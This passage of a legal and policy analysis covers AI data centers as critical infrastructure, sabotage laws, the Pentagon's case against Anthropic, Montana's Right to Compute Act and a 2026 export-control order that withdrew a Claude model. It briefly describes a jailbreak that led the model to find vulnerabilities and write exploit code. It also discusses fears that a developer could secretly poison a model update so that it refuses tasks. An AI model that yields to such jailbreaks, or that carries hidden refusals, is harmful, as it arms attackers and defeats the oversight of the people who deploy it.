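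Designation as critical infrastructure mostly brings help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. Even supporters doubt that the label alone would achieve much. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted by ClearanceJobs, criticized Washington for "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it".

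In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation made a broader proposal, that the government designate the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure. Its definition of the sector includes model weights and the systems developers use to evaluate their models, as well as buildings and chips. The broader definition matters for secrecy because a federal program already protects some information about critical infrastructure.

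### Secrecy for security information

Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program in 2002 to persuade companies to tell the government about their weaknesses. The program covers information that is not customarily public and relates to the security of critical infrastructure, such as an assessment of how an attacker could get in or a record of a past failure and its repair. The information is protected only if the company submits it voluntarily and asks for protection. A data center can qualify as critical infrastructure without having a sector of its own, because the statute defines the term by how vital a facility is.

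Once CISA accepts a submission, the public cannot obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act or state public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, government bodies and private parties cannot use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority faces prison and dismissal, as under the Trade Secrets Act. Officials may still use it to investigate a crime or share it with Congress.

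Suppose engineers at a data center company discover that a thief could copy model weights through the network that controls the cooling system. The company sends their assessment to CISA. A thief then uses that route, and a developer whose weights were stolen sues the company for negligence. The developer cannot use CISA's copy of the assessment. But the law does not restrict information that people obtain independently, so the developer can ask the court to order the company to produce its own copy, and can question the engineers under oath.

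The same limit preserves most regulators' powers. The Federal Trade Commission could still demand the assessment directly from the company, and information a company submits under legal compulsion does not count as voluntary. The program therefore hides documents from journalists and the public much more effectively than from investigators with subpoena power.

Model evaluations are a harder case. A test showing that a model helps beginners make a biological weapon concerns the model's danger to other people and has little to do with data center security. If the government treated models and evaluation systems themselves as critical infrastructure, a developer would have a better argument that the program covers the test result. The developer could then voluntarily submit the result to CISA and keep the submitted copy out of public view.

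### Sabotage penalties

Most sabotage laws have their own lists of protected property, so a federal designation as critical infrastructure would not automatically increase anyone's sentence. Oklahoma passed one such law in 2017, after protests against oil pipelines. Under it, a person who willfully damages a listed facility can go to prison for up to ten years. ALEC, an organization of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, based a model bill on Oklahoma's law.

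ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, a newer draft that a member submitted, expressly names data centers. ALEC posts such drafts before its members debate them, so this one is neither law nor official ALEC policy. Under the draft, knowingly disabling critical infrastructure without authority would be a felony. Sabotage, a more serious felony, would require an intent to disrupt the facility's operation, security or availability. Each state would set the sentences for both.

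The engineer's decision to stop a model to protect hospitals, against her manager's instructions, could count as sabotage under the draft. She meant to make the model unavailable, and the definition doesn't require a bad motive. An official with a valid shutdown order would be protected because the draft recognizes lawful governmental authority. The draft's summary says journalism, protest and other lawful conduct are protected, but the posted text has no general exceptions section.

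The ALEC draft may also worry whistleblowers. Its suggested penalty for stealing critical infrastructure information is up to 15 years in prison, or 20 if the information is worth at least $25,000 or the theft foreseeably threatens lives. The offender must intend to deprive the owner of the information's "use or benefit", or know or have reason to believe that it was stolen. An employee who copies a security report could argue that the company still has the original, but a prosecutor might answer that secrecy was part of the benefit.

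H.R. 3278, which Representative Pat Fallon introduced in May 2025, would punish computer crimes involving critical infrastructure far more harshly, with a minimum of 30 years in prison and a maximum of life, according to Congress.wiki. The site shows no progress on the bill since its introduction. A judge could not give a light sentence to an engineer convicted under it, however good her reasons. Security researchers would also face a much greater risk if prosecutors interpreted "critical infrastructure" broadly.

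The federal law against national-defense sabotage is already in force but has a stricter intent requirement. Prosecutors must prove that a person willfully damaged defense material, premises or utilities with intent to injure, interfere with or obstruct the national defense. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. During a war or a declared national emergency, a related offense carries up to 30 years and also covers people who have reason to believe their act may obstruct the country's defense.

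Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two other peace activists cut through the fences of a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee and splashed blood on a building that stored uranium. A federal appeals court threw out their sabotage convictions in 2015 because the government had not proved the required intent to impair the country's ability to defend itself.

| Law or proposal | Intent | Maximum sentence | Status |
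|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's 2017 law | Willful damage | 10 years | In force |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage offense | Intent to cause damage without authorization | Usually 10 years for a serious first offense | In force |
| ALEC draft, sabotage | Intent to disrupt operation, security or availability | Left to each state | Draft |
| H.R. 3278 | Depends on the underlying computer crime | Life, with a minimum of 30 years | Not passed |
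| National-defense sabotage | Intent to obstruct the national defense | 20 years, or life if someone dies | In force |

An engineer who stops a commercial model to protect hospitals probably lacks the intent required for national-defense sabotage. Her legal risk would be greater if she knew soldiers were relying on the model during an operation. Even then, she could argue that stopping software without harming it does not "injure" defense material. That argument would not help her under the computer misuse statute, which counts loss of availability as damage.

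### Pressure to keep a data center running

The case for keeping data centers open grows stronger as more people rely on them. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the public sector, in which a model's output is the main basis for an important decision. It also reports that 60 percent of critical infrastructure operators have adopted AI. The group wants the government to guarantee "continuity of compute", meaning that data centers keep working through attacks and accidents.

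Suppose hospitals use a model to read urgent scans while attackers use the same model to break into other hospitals. A shutdown would stop the attacks but delay the scans. Before ordering the shutdown, an agency might require the developer to close the attackers' accounts or disable the functions they use. If that failed, it could give hospitals a few hours to switch to another system before the shutdown took effect. A developer fighting a shutdown order in court would probably argue that the agency had ignored such options, and public reliance on the model would strengthen that argument.

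Duties to build resilient data centers can also make a physical shutdown less effective. A fully fault-tolerant site has duplicate power, cooling and computing hardware, and operators can keep backup systems hundreds of miles away. These backups also make it safer to close one site, since hospitals that rely on it can switch to another.

Governments sometimes forbid owners to shut down their own facilities. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, the Energy Department ordered the utility to keep it open. That power applies to electricity, and critical infrastructure status does not create a similar power over AI models. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to supply goods and services for national defense, might come closer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

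### Oversight and Senator Warner's data-center bill

Operators in critical sectors also face more government scrutiny. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring many of them to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, and the agency can subpoena a company it believes failed to report. Because these rules concern network security, officials would learn about a theft of model weights but not about a model that gives dangerous advice while working normally. Montana also requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy.

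The physical security of AI data centers has received less attention than the value of their equipment might suggest. According to the American Security Project, no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to them. Designating them as critical infrastructure would not automatically create such a rule, but it would give a single agency a reason to propose one.

Senator Warner's S.5054, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would require operators to disclose information regardless of designation. It covers data centers with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. Operators would report their water and electricity use, power contracts and backup generation, and federal agencies would publish the reports every year. King & Spalding explains that the bill would void confidentiality clauses that restrict the required disclosures,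 including those in contracts with landlords, water authorities and utilities. Operators could face penalties of $50,000 a day for negligent failures to comply and $100,000 a day for knowing ones.

S.5054 shows that a private promise of secrecy offers little protection against a statute. However, the bill covers facts about buildings, so outsiders would learn nothing from it about a model's training or safety tests. The operators' best objection is that the required reports include backup capacity and the fuel stored on site, from which a saboteur could work out how long a data center can run without the grid. Legislators could meet that objection by having regulators keep those figures confidential and publish the rest.

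The bill also does not name a federal enforcer, although states could choose to enforce it. King & Spalding considers it no more likely to pass this session than Warner's model-testing bill.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon treated the AI developer Anthropic as a possible saboteur by designating it a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could endanger sensitive systems.

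US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designations followed on March 3. The Pentagon then gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that a system people depend on can be hard to switch off.

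Hegseth relied on two statutes with different definitions of supply-chain risk, so the company brought two lawsuits.

| | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
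| Court | Federal trial court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

The California ruling also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized it.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Court papers show that Anthropic's supposed power to alter or disable Claude while it was in use was central to the Pentagon's original case. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memorandum behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during military operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a March 17 declaration, he called it reasonably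 likely that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic answered that it could not do this. It supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and cannot then "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or see what soldiers ask it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence that contradicted this.

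Unlike the hosted Claude that subscribers use, the military's copies stop only if the Pentagon or its contractors shut them down, so a shutdown order addressed to Anthropic alone would not stop them.

The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the "true concern" of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. They now said Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude so that it refused certain tasks.

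Judge Rita Lin found no reasonable basis for this fear. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot see, and the Pentagon controlled when it would install a new version. Its officials had also kept negotiating, and on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here". Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

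### Why the second court sided with the Pentagon

In April, the appeals court in Washington had already refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had warned that it could lose billions of dollars.

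In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but considered them irrelevant because the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

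When Anthropic repeated that it had no remote kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version. The Pentagon could keep an old version forever, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's power to alter the model therefore remained part of the case, although the judges were now concerned about future versions rather than the copies already in use.

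That reasoning has some force, because a customer cannot fully inspect a model's weights for hidden behavior, and testing may miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Joel Thayer makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, where he objects to a military supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". But every AI developer trains its own updates, so the danger of hidden behavior does not distinguish Anthropic from the companies that would replace it. The majority distinguished Anthropic by its refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract term, and rejected the free-speech claim on the ground that this refusal, not Anthropic's views on regulation, had led to the exclusion.

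Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the definition, and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November.

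The designation did not shut Claude down for anyone else, unlike the Commerce Department's June order, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as a global kill switch. But the ruling could discourage developers from building ways to stop their models remotely. A developer that kept an off switch in military copies, even purely for safety, would give the Pentagon the evidence that was missing from its case against Anthropic.

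## Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Pentagon treated an AI supplier's supposed off switch as a danger, whereas Montana's legislators considered requiring an off switch in January 2025 for AI that controls facilities such as dams and oil refineries. They removed that requirement before the bill became law in April. The resulting Right to Compute Act mainly limits state and local government. It does little to prevent an inspection, but it gives owners a new argument against a state shutdown order.

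### How the off switch disappeared

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, introduced the bill on January 24, 2025. It came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. The table compares the first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), with the enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025).

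| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of operators that let AI control critical facilities | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | Develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the AI |
| Backup plans | A fallback for running the facility without the AI, with yearly reviews and tests | None required |
| AI systems covered by that duty | Any machine-learning system | Only "critical" systems, which make or substantially influence a "consequential decision" |
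| Grounds for restricting computing | A compelling interest in public health or safety | Any compelling interest in protecting the public |
| Government actions covered | Laws, rules, permits, tests, fees and others | The same list without fees |
| Intellectual property and federal law | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first version of the bill would have required a dam operator to have a tested way to run the dam without AI. The enacted law requires only a written policy that takes account of a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. It sets no deadline for writing the policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

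Some operators may not need a policy. The act does not define a "consequential decision", so it is unclear whether software that opens a dam's gates makes one. The act also excludes technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. An operator who followed a chatbot's advice on when to open the gates could argue that this exclusion applied.

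The Senate's energy and technology committee made the change on February 25, when it approved an amended bill 13 to 0. Zolnikov had requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown duty, but the Montana Legislature's copy of it contains no explanation. The bill's recorded history shows no other amendments, so the committee presumably removed the health-or-safety limit at the same time. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) still lists the law under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

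After the amendment, Zolnikov said he wanted to avoid freezing out small innovators, according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. That aim does not explain the amendment well, because the shutdown duty would have fallen on operators of substations and refineries. The new sentence about federal plans suggests that legislators wanted to spare operators duplicate paperwork, but they could have done so without removing the shutdown duty.

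The amended bill passed the Senate 50–0 and the House 61–38. According to Olness and Dietrich's *Senate Bill 212* (2025), all 58 House Republicans and three Democrats voted for it. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on April 16, and it took effect immediately.

### What the government has to prove

The act's central clause requires restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the clause covers both a laptop and a frontier model's weights.

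This is essentially strict scrutiny, the test that xAI wanted a court to apply to California's training-data law. Courts normally reserve it for laws that burden fundamental rights such as free speech, and most business regulations need only a reasonable basis. The technology trade group NetChoice also called the test strict scrutiny in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), which supported a similar bill.

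The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It lists four examples but allows for others: ensuring that AI-controlled critical facilities have risk policies, dealing with fraud and deception, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and preventing nuisances from data centers.

The February changes dropped the health-or-safety limit, which let officials rely on other interests, such as privacy. But they also removed the ability to shut down AI-controlled facilities from the list of compelling interests. If a Montana agency now tried to require an off switch, it would have to persuade a court that the requirement served a compelling interest.

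The clause is also ambiguous. It covers government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If those words merely describe every restriction on computing, the act protects computing broadly. If they set a condition, an owner must first prove that a restriction infringes constitutional rights, and the act adds little to the constitution. A company might also have to show that it counts as a citizen.

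The act mostly doesn't cover rules about inspection and publication, because it applies only to government actions that restrict the "common or intended use" of computing resources. A developer that shows its weights to an inspector can still run the model. A state rule that banned a model's release until it passed a safety test would be covered, since the act expressly lists tests and permits.

In the same session, Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat, proposed a bill to limit health insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions and let regulators inspect their software. The bill illustrates the distinction, because a ban on automated denials would stop an insurer from using AI, while inspections alone would not.

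The legislature could still pass such a ban, because the Right to Compute Act is an ordinary statute and a court would probably treat a later, more specific law as an exception to it. The act therefore restrains agencies, counties and cities much more than it restrains the legislature. Its findings link computing to the property and free-speech clauses of Montana's constitution, which do bind the legislature, but only the courts can decide whether those clauses protect a right to compute.

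### Trade secrets and federal law

The act does not change rights under patent, copyright, trademark or trade-secret law. Someone who stole a copy of Claude's weights could not use the right to compute as a defense for running them. The act also does not strengthen a developer's trade-secret claims, so a regulator with legal power to inspect the weights in confidence would keep that power.

Another clause provides that the act does not preempt federal laws. A state could not override them anyway, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. The act also defines "government entity" to include only state and local bodies.

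### A sewage spill and an order to stop the model

Suppose a private company uses an AI model it owns to run sewage plants for several Montana towns. The model misjudges a storm and releases untreated sewage into a river. A state agency orders the company to stop using the model at every plant.

An agency that wants to issue an order against a company's AI system for controlling pumps needs authority from another statute, such as a pollution law, because the Right to Compute Act gives it none. The company then has to show that the act applies to the order. The act's list of government actions includes rules, policies and administrative practices but does not mention an order to a single company. The company could reply that the order carries out a rule or policy, and that officials could otherwise avoid the act by proceeding case by case. The agency might also argue that the company must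 show harm to both property and free expression, and that controlling pumps is not expression.

The agency and the company would probably disagree about whether the company was using the model for a lawful purpose. The agency would point out that the discharge was illegal, and the company would answer that it used the model to treat sewage and that the spill was an accident. The company has the better argument, since a lawful activity can have an unlawful result. It would lose if it had set the model to dump sewage at night to save money. The agency also could not make the purpose unlawful just by issuing the order, because the act would then protect nothing.

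If the act applies, the agency has to justify the order. Clean water is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether the order is necessary. The agency would need evidence that the model caused the spill and could cause another. It would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as having a person approve every release, would not work. A court would probably uphold an order to stop the model at one plant until the company fixes the fault. A permanent ban at every plant would be hard to defend unless the same fault affected them all.

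A plant that has no off switch for the model and cannot run without it might spill more sewage if the company obeyed the order. That would give the company a strong argument that the order was unnecessary or even harmful. The first version of the bill would have required a fallback for this situation.

If a hosted model serves both hospitals and the attackers breaking into their networks, the act protects the hospitals' lawful use but not the attackers' unlawful use. A state agency that ordered a full shutdown would therefore have to show that closing the attackers' accounts was not enough.

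The act has no exception for emergencies. An agency might have to justify an order within hours, even though most of the evidence would be in the company's logs. A judge could let the order stand while the case continued, but the act does not guarantee that.

A valid federal order to stop the same model would be unaffected, and the company would have to find its objections in federal law.

No court appears to have applied the act yet. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* describes how such laws should work but cites no ruling under Montana's act.

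### Reasons to want such a law

Supporters mainly object to rules that make people ask permission before using powerful computers. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute give the example of a family that needs special approval for a home server because officials consider it too powerful. They think California's vetoed 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, moved in that direction by basing duties on computing power, although they concede its thresholds targeted only the largest developers.

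Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof" and treats innovators as innocent until proven guilty. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute worried that requirements on developers could stifle startups and open-source models. According to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), states that adopt the right may also attract investment because builders would have less reason to fear a sudden ban.

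These arguments are more persuasive for laptops and small companies than for a model that runs a dam. Supporters Barkley and Chinault partly accept this, writing that legislators can require "human override mechanisms" for critical infrastructure without undermining the right. The enacted Montana law has no such requirement, and restoring the original shutdown duty would be consistent with their position.

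### What critics fear

Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the idea "deeply out of touch", citing polls that show broad support for AI rules. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state limits on local government, argues that legitimate reasons for regulation limit a person's right to compute. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), she gives the examples of protecting children and protecting older people from scams. Montana's act partly meets that objection by listing fraud and harmful deepfakes as compelling interests, though a local rule would still have to be narrowly tailored.

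Critics have a stronger case when they argue that the act makes harm harder to prevent. An agency can show what damage a sewage spill did, but it will struggle to prove that a model is too dangerous to run before it has hurt anyone. The agency may need to inspect the model to get evidence, and the act gives it no power to do so.

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* connects the laws to the boom in data centers. Under Montana's version, a county could act against a data center noisy enough to be a common-law nuisance. Higher electricity bills probably would not qualify as a nuisance, so a county that restricted a data center because of them would need to establish some other compelling interest.

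### The ALEC model and bills in other states

ALEC, which also drafted a sabotage law that would protect data centers, adopted a model right-to-compute bill on August 11, 2025, four months after Montana's became law. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* copies Montana's test and its four examples of compelling interests, but omits the requirement that operators write a risk policy for critical facilities controlled by AI. ALEC also advises states to put the act among their laws on regulatory takings and private property, although the act does not provide for compensating owners.

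In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed a constitutional amendment, which could have bound the legislature as well as agencies. The House killed it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Ammon then sponsored an ordinary bill and had an AI tool give spoken testimony for it at a hearing. The House passed that bill in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study on May 14 and it did not become law, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026).

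Ohio's bill would bind state agencies and local governments, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 392*. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2025, a month before ALEC adopted its model, so the bill may draw more directly on Montana's act than on ALEC's model. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, and the Alliance for the Great Lakes opposed it. A House committee approved an amended version on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. Legislators face a December deadline, and Trau's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) was pessimistic about AI legislation generally.

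South Carolina's bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Virginia legislators have also considered a right-to-compute bill. An Idaho bill would instead prohibit regulation that targets AI, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025).

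## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Montana's act could not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because a federal agency, the Commerce Department, issued the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours, and Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks. The dispute ended in a deal before any court ruled on the order.

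### Three days from launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a customer in Paris, an engineer in San Francisco on a work visa,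 and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. A customer later alleged in a lawsuit that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Lutnick's order left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's other models kept running. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though the checks would have given those customers less privacy.

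### Users who lost access without notice

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is hard to accept at face value, since Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. Legion argued more persuasively that it could permanently lose ground to competitors during the suspension.

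The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating the two systems. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before his administration made Anthropic cut off allies' access, President Trump had instructed US national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable AI systems that American forces depend on.

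A day's warning would have let these users move their work to another model. The government could reply that the warning would also have given attackers another day with Fable 5. The strength of that reply depends on how dangerous the flaw in the model's safeguards was.

### Two accounts of the flaw

The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

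Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, gave the administration's side. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of it. The company later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

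If those tests are accurate, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong. That account is in tension with the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau. Kessler told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses such risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

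Anthropic's comparison does not address Sacks's other charge, that the company refused to act when asked. Officials and the company may have judged the same finding by different standards. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models already on the market, while an official might have worried more that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with much greater hidden abilities and might do so again.

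### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15. On June 26 the department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

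- to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test them before release
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported. He wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

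The dispute therefore left officials with more access for inspection than they could legally demand. The president's executive order of June 2 had only invited developers to submit models for testing. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" against those that stayed away. Developers can still decline to submit their models, but they have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

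### The legal chain behind the letter

Lutnick's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods and information that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations.

These rules cover intangible technology as well as goods. Model weights fit that category well, because a foreign laboratory would need them to run the model itself. The Biden administration had put some weights on the government's list of controlled items, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, so the department needed another way to control Fable 5.

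The rules also treat some transfers inside the United States as exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. An export rule could therefore apply to Anthropic's own staff in San Francisco.

BIS can immediately impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The bureau does not have to consult the public first, and it normally keeps the letter private. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this letter was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

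The rule Lutnick cited is much narrower. It concerns uses by the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not say which of these uses Fable 5 would assist, or why the rule should stop a Canadian from using the model to build software for lawyers.

He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for such controls (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one. Even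 if that is generally true of such letters, the department may still have had to follow the statutory process before treating Fable 5 as an emerging technology.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Users send Fable 5 text over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. If this exchange does not release technology, the deemed-export rule gave the department no power to stop foreigners in the United States from using the model.

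Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing about the technology. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

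The department's best reply is that users can copy a model through distillation. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing this because it has often complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by questioning them systematically. Harvard Law Review answers that people can also extract source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat sharing object code as a release. That comparison is weaker if distillation is cheap and works well. But distillation was not the problem Amazon reported, and a developer can limit it by watching for suspicious volumes of requests.

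Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the department would apply its controls to the model's answers. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might itself qualify as technology. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify that, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

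| What the foreign person receives | Is it likely to be a release of technology? |
|---|---|
| The weights, as an Anthropic employee | Probably, because the weights are the technology |
| Ordinary answers, as a user in the United States | Doubtful, because the answers do not reveal the weights |
| Ordinary answers, as a user abroad | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| An answer with information needed for a controlled item | Possibly, but only that answer |

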